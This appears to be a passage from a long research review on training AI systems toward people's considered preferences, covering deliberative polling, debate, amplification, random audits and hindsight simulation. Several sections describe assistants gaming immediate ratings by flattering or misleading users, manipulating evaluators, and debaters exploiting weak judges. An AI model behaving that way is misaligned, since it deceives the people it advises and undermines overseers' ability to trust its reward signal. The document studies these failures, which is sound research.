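Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that most divided Republicans from Democrats. Some opinions changed a great deal:

| Proposal | Party | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
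| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

These are among the largest changes. Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap between the two parties' mean ratings fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three-quarters of it remained after the weekend. The control group hardly changed.

The control group matters most for people who began at 0 or 10. They could move in only one direction, so some would have given a milder answer the second time even if they had stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues found that these people's average positions moved closer together on all 26 proposals, and significantly more than those of similar people in the control group.

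The deliberative polling weekend changed people's opinions, but a control group that stays at home can't show which part of the weekend caused the change. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion seems to be necessary, perhaps because people need to work through arguments with others or because they give in to the people around them.

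The organizers took precautions against social pressure. Nobody voted in front of the group, the final questionnaires were confidential, and the moderators were trained to hide their own views. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Some of the reported reasons also concerned the merits of the proposals. Democrats worried about the cost of the more ambitious economic proposals, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different living costs.

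Coming to like one's opponents is a subtler social influence and is harder to exclude. Democrats' feelings toward Republicans rose from 19 to 33 on a 0-to-100 scale of warmth, and Republicans' feelings toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Someone who comes to like her opponents may listen properly to their arguments for the first time, or she may find it unpleasant to keep disagreeing with them. Either would produce a changed answer on a confidential form.

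The weekend also left little time to think about each proposal. If each of the five areas had one 90-minute group discussion and one 90-minute session with experts, participants had 15 hours for 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes each.

### What was left ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again in July 2020. They combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

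| Area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Participants had lost about 70% of the change in their views on immigration and over 80% of the changes on foreign policy and the economy. They kept nearly all of a small change on health care. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group over the whole period, there appeared to be no long-term effect on policy views. Participants still voted differently from the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

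They don't regard the reversion as a failure, because a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. On this view, the answers from the end of the weekend are the better labels. But people can also go back to an earlier opinion for good reasons. They may learn something the briefing left out, or notice at home that an argument had impressed them mainly because a likeable person made it. The scores are the same in either case. To find out why people reverted, a researcher could remind them of the arguments ten months later and see whether they return to the opinion they held at the end of the weekend.

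### Asking people to settle their own contradictions

Revision experiments change far fewer things at once. The experimenter only points out that two of a person's answers conflict, without providing new facts about the options or a group to argue with.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer carefully. One such rule is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider the choices or withdraw their support for the rule. The published data cover 224 people in a laboratory at Ohio State University and 500 in a shorter online experiment.

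In their 2019 working paper on the experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that a majority wanted to follow the rules and revised their lottery choices to fit them. They conclude that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes by people's own standards.

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people say which side of a conflict should give way. Records of behaviour, such as the office worker's snacks, don't include that information.

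The experimenter may still have influenced the answer. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching", because people have to learn what a rule means before they can endorse it, and a clear explanation of a rule can sound like a recommendation. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball more directly confronted people with their own inconsistent answers about risk, which also suggests that something needs correcting. This is less of a concern with Nielsen and Rehbeck's design, because a person who felt obliged to remove the conflict could do so by dropping the rule.

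Consistency also leaves a lot undecided. Suppose the woman is choosing a flat in the new city. She prefers the central flat to the large one, the large one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the central one. If she accepts transitivity, she has to reverse at least one of these preferences:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Cheap over central | Central, large, cheap |
| Central over large | Large, cheap, central |
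| Large over cheap | Cheap, central, large |

Each flat comes first in one of the three orders, so a developer can't tell from the rule alone which flat to recommend. The participant's own revision shows which one, but she might have revised differently if the experimenter had shown her the three pairs in a different sequence.

### Dialogues that help a person state a reward

Two groups have built reflection into how they collect preferences for AI. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) uses a language model to interview each person and then predict that person's judgments.

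In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated character gather apples in an orchard it shared with others, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few varied examples. A language model guessed which features mattered to the person and suggested others to consider. After the person replied, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. A language model then read the whole conversation and predicted the person's verdict on new examples. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when it couldn't avoid harming somebody. The dialogues lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average.

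Blair and colleagues compared this system with one that used people's examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on 30 labels from each person.

| Predictor | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person | 59% | 79% |
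| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first task. The dialogue helped in both studies, although the 12-point gain in the second has a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27. Plain labels did better in the second study, where people agreed more with one another and a network could learn from 30 labels per person instead of the six examples discussed in the dialogue.

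The higher accuracy shows that the conversation helped the model predict what people said next. People may have explained themselves more clearly, or the conversation may have changed their definitions and given the model a record of the change. The figures don't show that reflection improved anybody's judgment, because Blair and colleagues collected the test labels only after the dialogue and there are no earlier labels to compare them with.

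Reflection seems to have changed some people's preferences. In interviews, five of the 21 people in the first study described reconsidering their idea of respect when the system suggested alternatives. Someone who had thought only about whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard might start to care about whether it collected rubbish first. That person may have discovered something they really value, but a system could also become more accurate this way by steering people toward features it already takes into account. A developer could check for this by giving similar people different suggestions and seeing whether they arrived at the same definitions.

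People did not all reach the same definition. Agreement between their labels was 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for the car, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Without labels from before the dialogue, nobody can tell whether reflection increased or reduced agreement.

### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people directly which direction reflection should take someone. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and discussed with GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

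GPT-4 turned each conversation into a "values card", a short list of things the person pays attention to in such a choice because they matter in themselves. For the woman's question about moving, one card might be about ways for a couple to share daily life, and another about making sure neither partner gives up the means to leave.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

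About 89% of participants felt that the process had represented them well. After seeing a value that others had judged wiser than theirs and one that others had judged less wise, 89% also thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. The process scored higher than a method that Klingefjord and colleagues tried on similar samples, in which people vote on one another's written principles. Participants gave these ratings shortly after using the process, so the ratings have the same weakness as the evening ratings of advice.

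The main evidence that the graph captures reflection is that people largely agreed about which way the arrows should point, and that the arrows formed only one small cycle. In a cycle, people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. But this graph had few chances to form cycles. Linking 85 values together takes at least 84 arrows, so if the graph is all in one piece, only 16 arrows are left to close loops. Even if a coin toss decided each arrow's direction, a loop of three would form a cycle only a quarter of the time.

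The stories are a more serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. One could test this by writing stories in which the person moves from B to A instead. If most readers also think that person has become wiser, then the storytelling produced the arrow from A to B.

GPT-4, which conducts the interviews, also shapes the values. If someone begins with "Abortion is murder", it asks what she pays attention to in her own choices until she describes something that fits on a card. About 97% of participants got that far. This questioning may uncover the concern behind a slogan, but it also removes some disagreement before anybody compares values, because no card expresses the view of a person who thinks the slogan is the whole point.

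One result suggests that the graph can identify values held by people with relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in conversations with women who had had or considered an abortion. As more people's judgments came in, this value rose in a ranking that gives extra weight to arrows from highly ranked values, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value on one question, but a developer would hope for this kind of result because people who had not faced the choice were recognizing the view of some who had.

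*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into "thick models of value", which record why someone values something as well as how she ranks her options. Edelman and colleagues want these models to distinguish changes a person would endorse after further reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. If that worked, it would answer the central question about all of these experiments. But the test relies on what the person would think after further reflection, so it needs an independent account of good reflection. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

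### Comparing two ways of reflecting

Suppose a developer recruits 200 people who face a choice like the woman's, and 80% are inclined to move. Half of the 200, chosen at random, spend a week talking to people who have moved for a partner, and the other half spend it with a careers adviser. Afterwards, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second would move, and either result alone would look like a successful deliberation.

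Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so if there is a single correct share, it is about the same for both. Because 70% and 40% are 30 points apart, the developer can tell that at least one of the procedures is wrong by 15 points or more, even without knowing the correct share.

Participants in America in One Room averaged 3.17 on immigration at the end of the weekend and 4.01 ten months later, a difference of 0.84 points. Unless events in between changed what they had reason to want, at least one of those averages was 0.42 points or more from their considered view.

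Agreement between the groups is less informative. If both had ended at 40%, the calculation would give a minimum error of zero, but both procedures might have left out the same important fact. The procedures might also have persuaded different kinds of people and reached the same total by chance.

Comparisons like this need many people and many runs, which has made them expensive. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues are studying whether automated deliberation can reach far more people than in-person weekend meetings. An automated moderator would also let researchers change one feature of a discussion while keeping the rest the same.

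Hours of reflection are most useful when people lack information that someone else can give them. A voter can learn in an afternoon what a policy would cost, and the woman can learn in a week how many employers in the new city are hiring. But neither the careers adviser nor the couples can tell her how she will feel about her work after three years away from it. A developer has to either wait to see how she feels or find a way to predict it.

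## Training on the predicted outcome of a longer deliberation

If a model could predict what people would conclude after ten hours of thought, a developer would need real ten-hour deliberations only occasionally, to train and check the model.

### Random audits

Christiano describes such an arrangement in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever an automated system needs a person's judgment, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. It also flips a biased coin, and consults the person only if the coin lands heads. The person can then think for as long as necessary and answer well after the system has acted.

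Suppose an assistant advises on 10,000 decisions like the woman's, and a careful verdict on each takes ten hours. Deliberating on all of them would take 100,000 hours, or about a year's work for 50 people. Auditing a random 1% would take 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person. Christiano's example uses an audit probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000 decisions, which would suit only a system in very wide use.

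The developer can score the assistant only on the audited cases. If these were always the decisions involving more than £10,000, the assistant could get a perfect score by predicting considered verdicts for those and evening ratings for everything else. When the assistant cannot tell which cases the developer will audit, every case has the same 1% chance of counting:

Expected loss on audits = 0.01 × total loss on all 10,000 decisions

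Anything that lowers one side also lowers the other, so the assistant does best by always predicting the considered verdict. If evening ratings and considered verdicts differ in 1,000 of the decisions, an assistant that predicts evening ratings would average about ten errors in its 100 audits.

This gives the assistant the right incentive but may not give it enough data, since 100 verdicts are far fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. Christiano expects a capable predictor to need few audits, because it can use everything else it knows about people. Anyone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A hundred audits can also miss an unreliable assistant. One that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 and would give bad advice on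 about 300 of the 10,000 decisions.

Audits can also compare the system with the people it serves. Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision and testing whether a person answering at once or an AI system better predicts the result of a long deliberation. If the system predicted the woman's ten-hour verdict better than her evening rating did, that rating would be a weak reason to overrule the system.

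Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure must come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. Audits don't correct the second kind. If most people who think for ten hours overlook the same pension rule, the best prediction of their verdict will contain the same mistake. Longer deliberation might expose it, but the same 1,000 hours covers only 25 audits of a working week each, or a single audit of six months, and no number of hours is enough to reach the fully informed verdict.

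### Verdicts the system can change

An assistant rewarded for favourable verdicts can earn them by giving better advice or by making the people who deliberate easier to please. It might influence them by writing the briefing they read. It might also change the person it advises. A woman who moves on its advice, for example, will judge that advice with whatever preferences she has formed by moving.

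In an appendix to their report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the person who evaluates an outcome from the people who live in it. Someone who has not moved would evaluate a prediction of the woman's year in the new city, so the assistant would gain nothing by making her easily satisfied. They acknowledge that the evaluator may not want the same things as the person whose life it is.

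They also discuss manipulation that the person doesn't recognize, even years later. A viewer watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later she devotes herself to making paperclips, and sees nothing wrong with how she came to that view. Beforehand, she would have been indifferent between watching this advertisement and many others. A system that could predict what she would conclude after each one would find that she rejects paperclips in almost every case, and could discount the exception.

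An unusual conclusion may be the sound one, however. In a counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, people who breathe slightly wrong air lose their judgment so slowly that nobody notices. Most possible atmospheres would have this effect, so the average conclusion would be the deranged one. They would therefore give more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. This again requires assuming which conditions are good for reflection.

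### A direct test

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested whether many quick judgments and a few slow ones are enough to predict slow judgments. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the estimation task, people said how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, such as a blue whale's weight and 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the fact-checking task, they judged statements by American politicians and journalists and could search online. Everyone answered quickly and then had two chances to revise:

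| Task | Quick judgment | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 15 seconds | 60 more | 180 more |
| Fact-checking | 30 seconds | 90 more | 360 more |

The longest deliberation therefore lasted just over four minutes in one task and eight in the other. The team then trained several algorithms to predict slow judgments, sometimes hiding most of the slow judgments in the training data. The best overall was a regression that pooled everyone's judgments of the same question. These are its average squared errors, where lower is better, beside two simple rules:

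| Prediction | Estimation | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression, no slow judgments hidden | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Regression, 97% of slow judgments hidden | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |

With 97% of the slow judgments hidden, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over the 50% rule in estimation and about 70% in fact-checking. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who can collect only a few long deliberations.

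In the last row, a predictor that had every fact and predicted that people would reach the truth did much worse than one that always answered 50%. To predict a person's verdict after eight minutes, a system has to account for what she will still get wrong.

Evans and colleagues judged their own dataset inadequate. The quick and slow judgments were too alike. The median participant answered only five questions in each task, so the team could not separate differences between people from noise, and could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could not learn from the wording which questions people would find hard. The regression ignored both the wording and the identity of the person, so it would have had no information about a new question that nobody had answered, which is the kind an assistant constantly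 faces.

Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an earlier pilot that gave people up to nine minutes for fact-checking. Fact-checking accuracy rose from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, and estimation accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. But the fact-checkers' confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to get worse with time. This happened even as they changed their minds less often, in 12% of cases in the second period and 5% in the fourth.

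Both tasks had true answers. Evans and colleagues also tried a third task that had no true answers, in which they asked researchers how useful particular machine-learning papers were for their own work. This task came closest to measuring a considered preference, but too few volunteers took part.

The 2018 team struggled to train language models on so little data without overfitting, and thought a model with strong language and reasoning skills would do better. Current models have far more of the necessary knowledge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, without any help, picked the true statement from pairs about little-known scientific and technological developments about 85% of the time. This is progress on predicting facts, but the 2018 results show that predicting people is a different task.

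### Simulating a particular person

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) tested whether a language model could answer surveys as specific people would. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the model the transcripts. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers after two weeks, a simulation performing at that level would match 68% of her answers.

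Peng, Toubia and colleagues got less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built simulations of individual people from extensive data about each one, then compared the simulations' answers with the real people's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data improved predictions of how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answers.

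The two results are compatible because a simulation that gives everybody the most popular answer can match most people's answers without containing any information about how they differ. A two-hour interview is also likely to touch on the topics covered in surveys, but it may not touch on what new experiments test.

Both projects compared simulations with answers that people gave without a long deliberation. A better test for idealized preferences would give a model someone's answers from before a weekend of deliberation and ask it to predict their answers afterwards. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers change. A model that copies every earlier answer scores 80% without predicting any effect of reflection. A model that correctly predicts 100 of the changes, and wrongly predicts a change in 50 of the other 800 answers, scores 85%, and the five-point gain over copying is the relevant measure of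 how well it predicts the effects of reflection.

A developer could easily have a model write out a year of the woman's thoughts a thousand times. But nobody can tell whether the simulated changes of mind resemble real ones unless some people actually deliberate for that long.

### Deliberations that nobody could run

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) defined an AI system's goal in terms of a deliberation that would never take place. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to find out what is good, rather than specifying it directly. As the post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the proposal, someone makes a mathematical model of one human brain and describes an environment in which that brain would reflect on the good for centuries. The system's goal is to maximize whatever the brain finally settles on. The post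 compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100), a definition that is exact even though nobody can compute the number.

The definition produces no labels to train on, so the system has to reason about what the simulated person would conclude. In the discussion at *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano hopes that if we can foresee some of those conclusions, such as that torture is bad, a system as capable as us can too.

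One commenter objected that we don't predict the outcome of a person's deliberation by studying the formula that defines it. Suppose the formula contained only a cryptographic hash of her brain data, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original. It would still specify the same person, but a system that couldn't reverse the hash would learn nothing about her from the formula. The system would again have to rely on evidence from people's behaviour and stated opinions.

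Other commenters doubted that the reflection would go well. Someone with complete control of her surroundings and unlimited computing power might put off the question forever, or her values might drift. Christiano conceded that a person who realized she was hypothetical might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that choices that seem technical would affect the result. Hunger makes people worse at reasoning, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes them care about others, so a modeller who leaves hunger out is making an ethical decision. Christiano did not think the definition was adequate. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

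In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues sketched a version closer to ordinary life. A person considers possible versions of herself one day ahead and picks the one she would most trust to decide. That version picks another, and so on, with the system predicting each choice. After many steps, the system chooses its action by predicting how much the last version would like it. Each version has to judge only the next short step, but errors can build up. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing an uncorrected error, a chain of 100 steps would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one. They reply that people run the same risk by living from day to day.

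They think a system needs to keep people safe, and keep enough resources and influence available on their behalf, until those people have worked out what they want. They do not expect it to predict in detail what people will think in the distant future. In the woman's case, the assistant might help her arrange six months' leave from her job so that she can try the new city. That would often be better than confidently predicting how she will feel.

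### Amplification

Iterated amplification, another of Christiano's proposals, builds a long deliberation out of short ones. A person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, each of which handles a smaller question. The developer then trains the model to give the person's answer directly, a step called distillation. The process repeats with harder questions and copies of the improved model. Ought, a research group that worked with Evans, points out on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the first round of distillation is much like predicting slow judgments.

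Suppose a person thinks for one hour and puts ten questions to a model that can do an hour's worth of thinking on each. Her answer then reflects 11 hours of thought. If the developer distils this process perfectly into the model, her next answer reflects 1 + 10 × 11, or 111 hours, and the one after that 1,111 hours, more than half a working year.

Errors can multiply just as fast. If each of the ten answers has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, and any wrong answer makes the result wrong, the first round is right 82% of the time. The second round relies on ten answers of that quality, so it is right only about 13% of the time. Amplification therefore depends on the person noticing when the answers don't fit together.

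It also works better for questions that can be divided into parts. Copies of a model can separately look into rents, pensions and vacancies, but the question of how to weigh a career against living with a partner is harder to divide. A real person who thought about that question for six months would also be changed by those months, whereas 1,111 hours of deliberation assembled from short pieces contain a lot of reasoning but no new experience.

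### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Training rewards each model when the judge picks its answer. Each debater therefore has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge might need days to find alone, so a judgment that takes minutes might substitute for a much longer one.

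Formal work on debate addresses a problem similar to that of idealized preferences. It represents a task as a computation that occasionally requires a human judgment, and it treats those judgments as correct by definition (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). Its theorems guarantee that an efficient verifier can catch a false claim about the result with only a few human judgments. The computation could in principle be a long deliberation. But if the human judgments are biased, the result will be too, and the verifier will still count it as correct.

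Researchers test debate on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the basic design, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, other people had a single consultant that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
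|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The group started below 50%, so people who dropped their earlier view and guessed at random would have gained almost nine points. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 is no evidence of that.

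Debate seems to do more to prevent harmful persuasion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views judged claims about COVID-19. After a debate, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% after hearing from a single consultant. An earlier experiment summarized in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. An assistant that gives the woman one well-argued recommendation plays the same role as the consultant.

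Results from training are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge improved at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. In another study they cite, models exploited flawed rewards less after debate training than after ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of debate with other forms of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

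All these studies could count errors because they had answer keys. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because earlier judges had favoured whoever spoke second. If the woman heard the case for her partner and then chose her career after hearing the case for it, there would be no answer key for checking whether she was persuaded by the argument itself or by hearing it last.

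### Market making

Market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, is the method that trains most directly on the outcome of a deliberation. One model predicts what a person will believe after hearing all the arguments, and is trained with her final opinion as the label. A second model supplies the arguments and is rewarded according to how far each one moves the first model's prediction.

Suppose the first model predicts a 70% chance that the woman will end up in favour of moving. The second model points out that she would lose part of her pension, and the prediction falls to 45%. With training, the first model should learn to expect such arguments and start at 45%. When no argument from the second model can change its prediction, it is predicting what she would think after hearing everything the second model could tell her.

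A false argument can shift the prediction as effectively as a true one. The second model could then earn more reward by showing that the argument is false, if it can find a rebuttal that she believes. If her final view depends on which argument she hears first, the second model's choice of order will partly determine the label.

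## Hindsight, regret and delayed feedback as training labels

Unlike a simulated deliberation, a hindsight label can draw on the woman's experience of living in the new city. To get that label, a developer can either wait a year or simulate the year.

### Rating a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a method in which a user talks to an assistant and acts on its advice. A language model used as a world model then simulates the consequences, and an evaluator rates the assistant only after seeing them.

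Foresight value is how good the user expects her future to be, given what she believes when the conversation ends. Hindsight value is how good that future is on average according to the world model. Ordinary RLHF collects the rating straight away, so it rewards foresight value, which an assistant can increase just by making the user more optimistic.

Suppose the woman has a 20% chance of finding comparable work in the new city. Moving is worth 10 to her if she finds it and -5 if she doesn't, and staying is worth 0. An honest assistant tells her the chance is 20%, while an encouraging one leads her to believe it is 70%.

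| Assistant | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Stays | 0 | 0 |
| Encouraging | Moves | 5.5 | -2 |

Immediate ratings favour the encouraging assistant, and hindsight ratings favour the honest one.

This works only if the assistant's words cannot alter the simulated facts. A developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant's words still affect whether the simulated woman moves, but once she has moved, her chance of finding work is 20% whatever the assistant told her. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no reason to distort her expectations, because the model's errors do not depend on what the assistant says.

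But the errors can depend on her actions. If the world model puts her chance of finding work at 40%, moving has a simulated value of 1, and training rewards the assistant for getting her to move, by exaggerating if necessary. The evaluator considers both the conversation and the outcome, so flattery may still earn some credit.

A simulation also has to end at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight comparisons approach the ideal ones as the simulated period gets longer, if the evaluator's choices have the kind of noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The period must be longer when later months lose importance more slowly. After a year, up to 25% of the largest possible difference between two choices is still to come if each month counts 10% less than the one before, and up to 88% if each month counts 1% less.

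### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot can see the table of the products' features.

True utility is 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who pays $1,860 for a different one gets 0.77.

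A large language model played the customers who supplied the training labels. After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, one small chatbot earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was -0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which made them less accurate, utility still reached 0.12.

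Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, they randomly assigned half the people to a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF and half to one trained with hindsight. People rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

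| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from -1 to 1 | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight chatbot but not for the other.

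This is good evidence that hindsight can remove an incentive to mislead people about facts. It is much weaker evidence about idealized preferences, because the experimenters defined true utility and told participants what to require, so nobody had to discover what anyone wanted. The hindsight information was also the fact that decided whether a purchase scored above or below zero. No table lists whether the woman's new city meets her requirements, and she may not know what they are.

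The training labels also depended on how well the simulated customers resembled real ones. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people for each, the simulation matched the majority every time on which of two shops' chatbots was better. But with only ten scenarios, a simulation that matched the majority 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable $950 model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and found that it had adjustable racks, so seeing how the purchase turned out gave no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tried "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator all the information, and it brought ratings and utility closer together.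 Outside a simulation, the woman can have only partial hindsight.

Training only on shopping tasks also improved honesty on other tasks. On a benchmark that tests whether models make up information, one model averaged 50% accuracy after training with hindsight labels, compared with 44% before training and 43% after ordinary RLHF. So a developer might use hindsight labels from tasks with checkable outcomes to make an assistant more truthful about the move, even without good labels for the move itself.

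### Good advice and good luck

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. In "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), Baron and Hershey asked people to rate decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and found that they rated the same decision more highly when it turned out well. A hindsight label therefore reflects luck as well as the quality of the advice.

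Suppose one method of advising people works 70% of the time and another works 60% of the time. If a developer compares one outcome from each, only the better method succeeds in 28% of comparisons, and only the worse method succeeds in 18%. So when the outcomes differ, the label favours the worse method 39% of the time.

This noise averages out, but slowly. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. To meet that standard, the number of outcomes needed for each kind of advice is about

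(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350

A difference of five percentage points instead of ten would take about four times as many.

Developers also lose touch with many of the people whose outcomes they need. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. About a year later, 439 of them, or 37%, answered a second survey. At that rate, a developer who needs 700 outcomes has to start with almost 1,900 people. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't. If moving worked out for 60% of people, and half of them reply but only a quarter of the others do, the success rate among those who reply will be 75%.

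Simulation avoids both problems, because a developer can run the woman's year hundreds of times for each reply and nobody drops out. Averaging the runs removes the effect of luck, but not any error that the world model makes in every run.

A label that records only whether the advice worked also leaves out how bad a failure can be. Training on it would favour advice that succeeds 70% of the time over the alternative, even if each failure of that advice cost the woman her savings and the alternative's failures cost her nothing.

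### When the verdict comes from a changed person

Liang and colleagues define utility as a sum over everything that happens during the period, but an evaluator gives the hindsight rating at the end of it. The sum and the rating can differ a great deal when people adapt. Suppose moving lowers the woman's contentment by 4 points, and she recovers half of the remaining loss every six months. The loss is 1 point after a year and 0.06 points after three years. Her total loss over the three years is equivalent to being nearly 3 points less content for one year, but a rating based on how she feels on the last day would include almost none of it.

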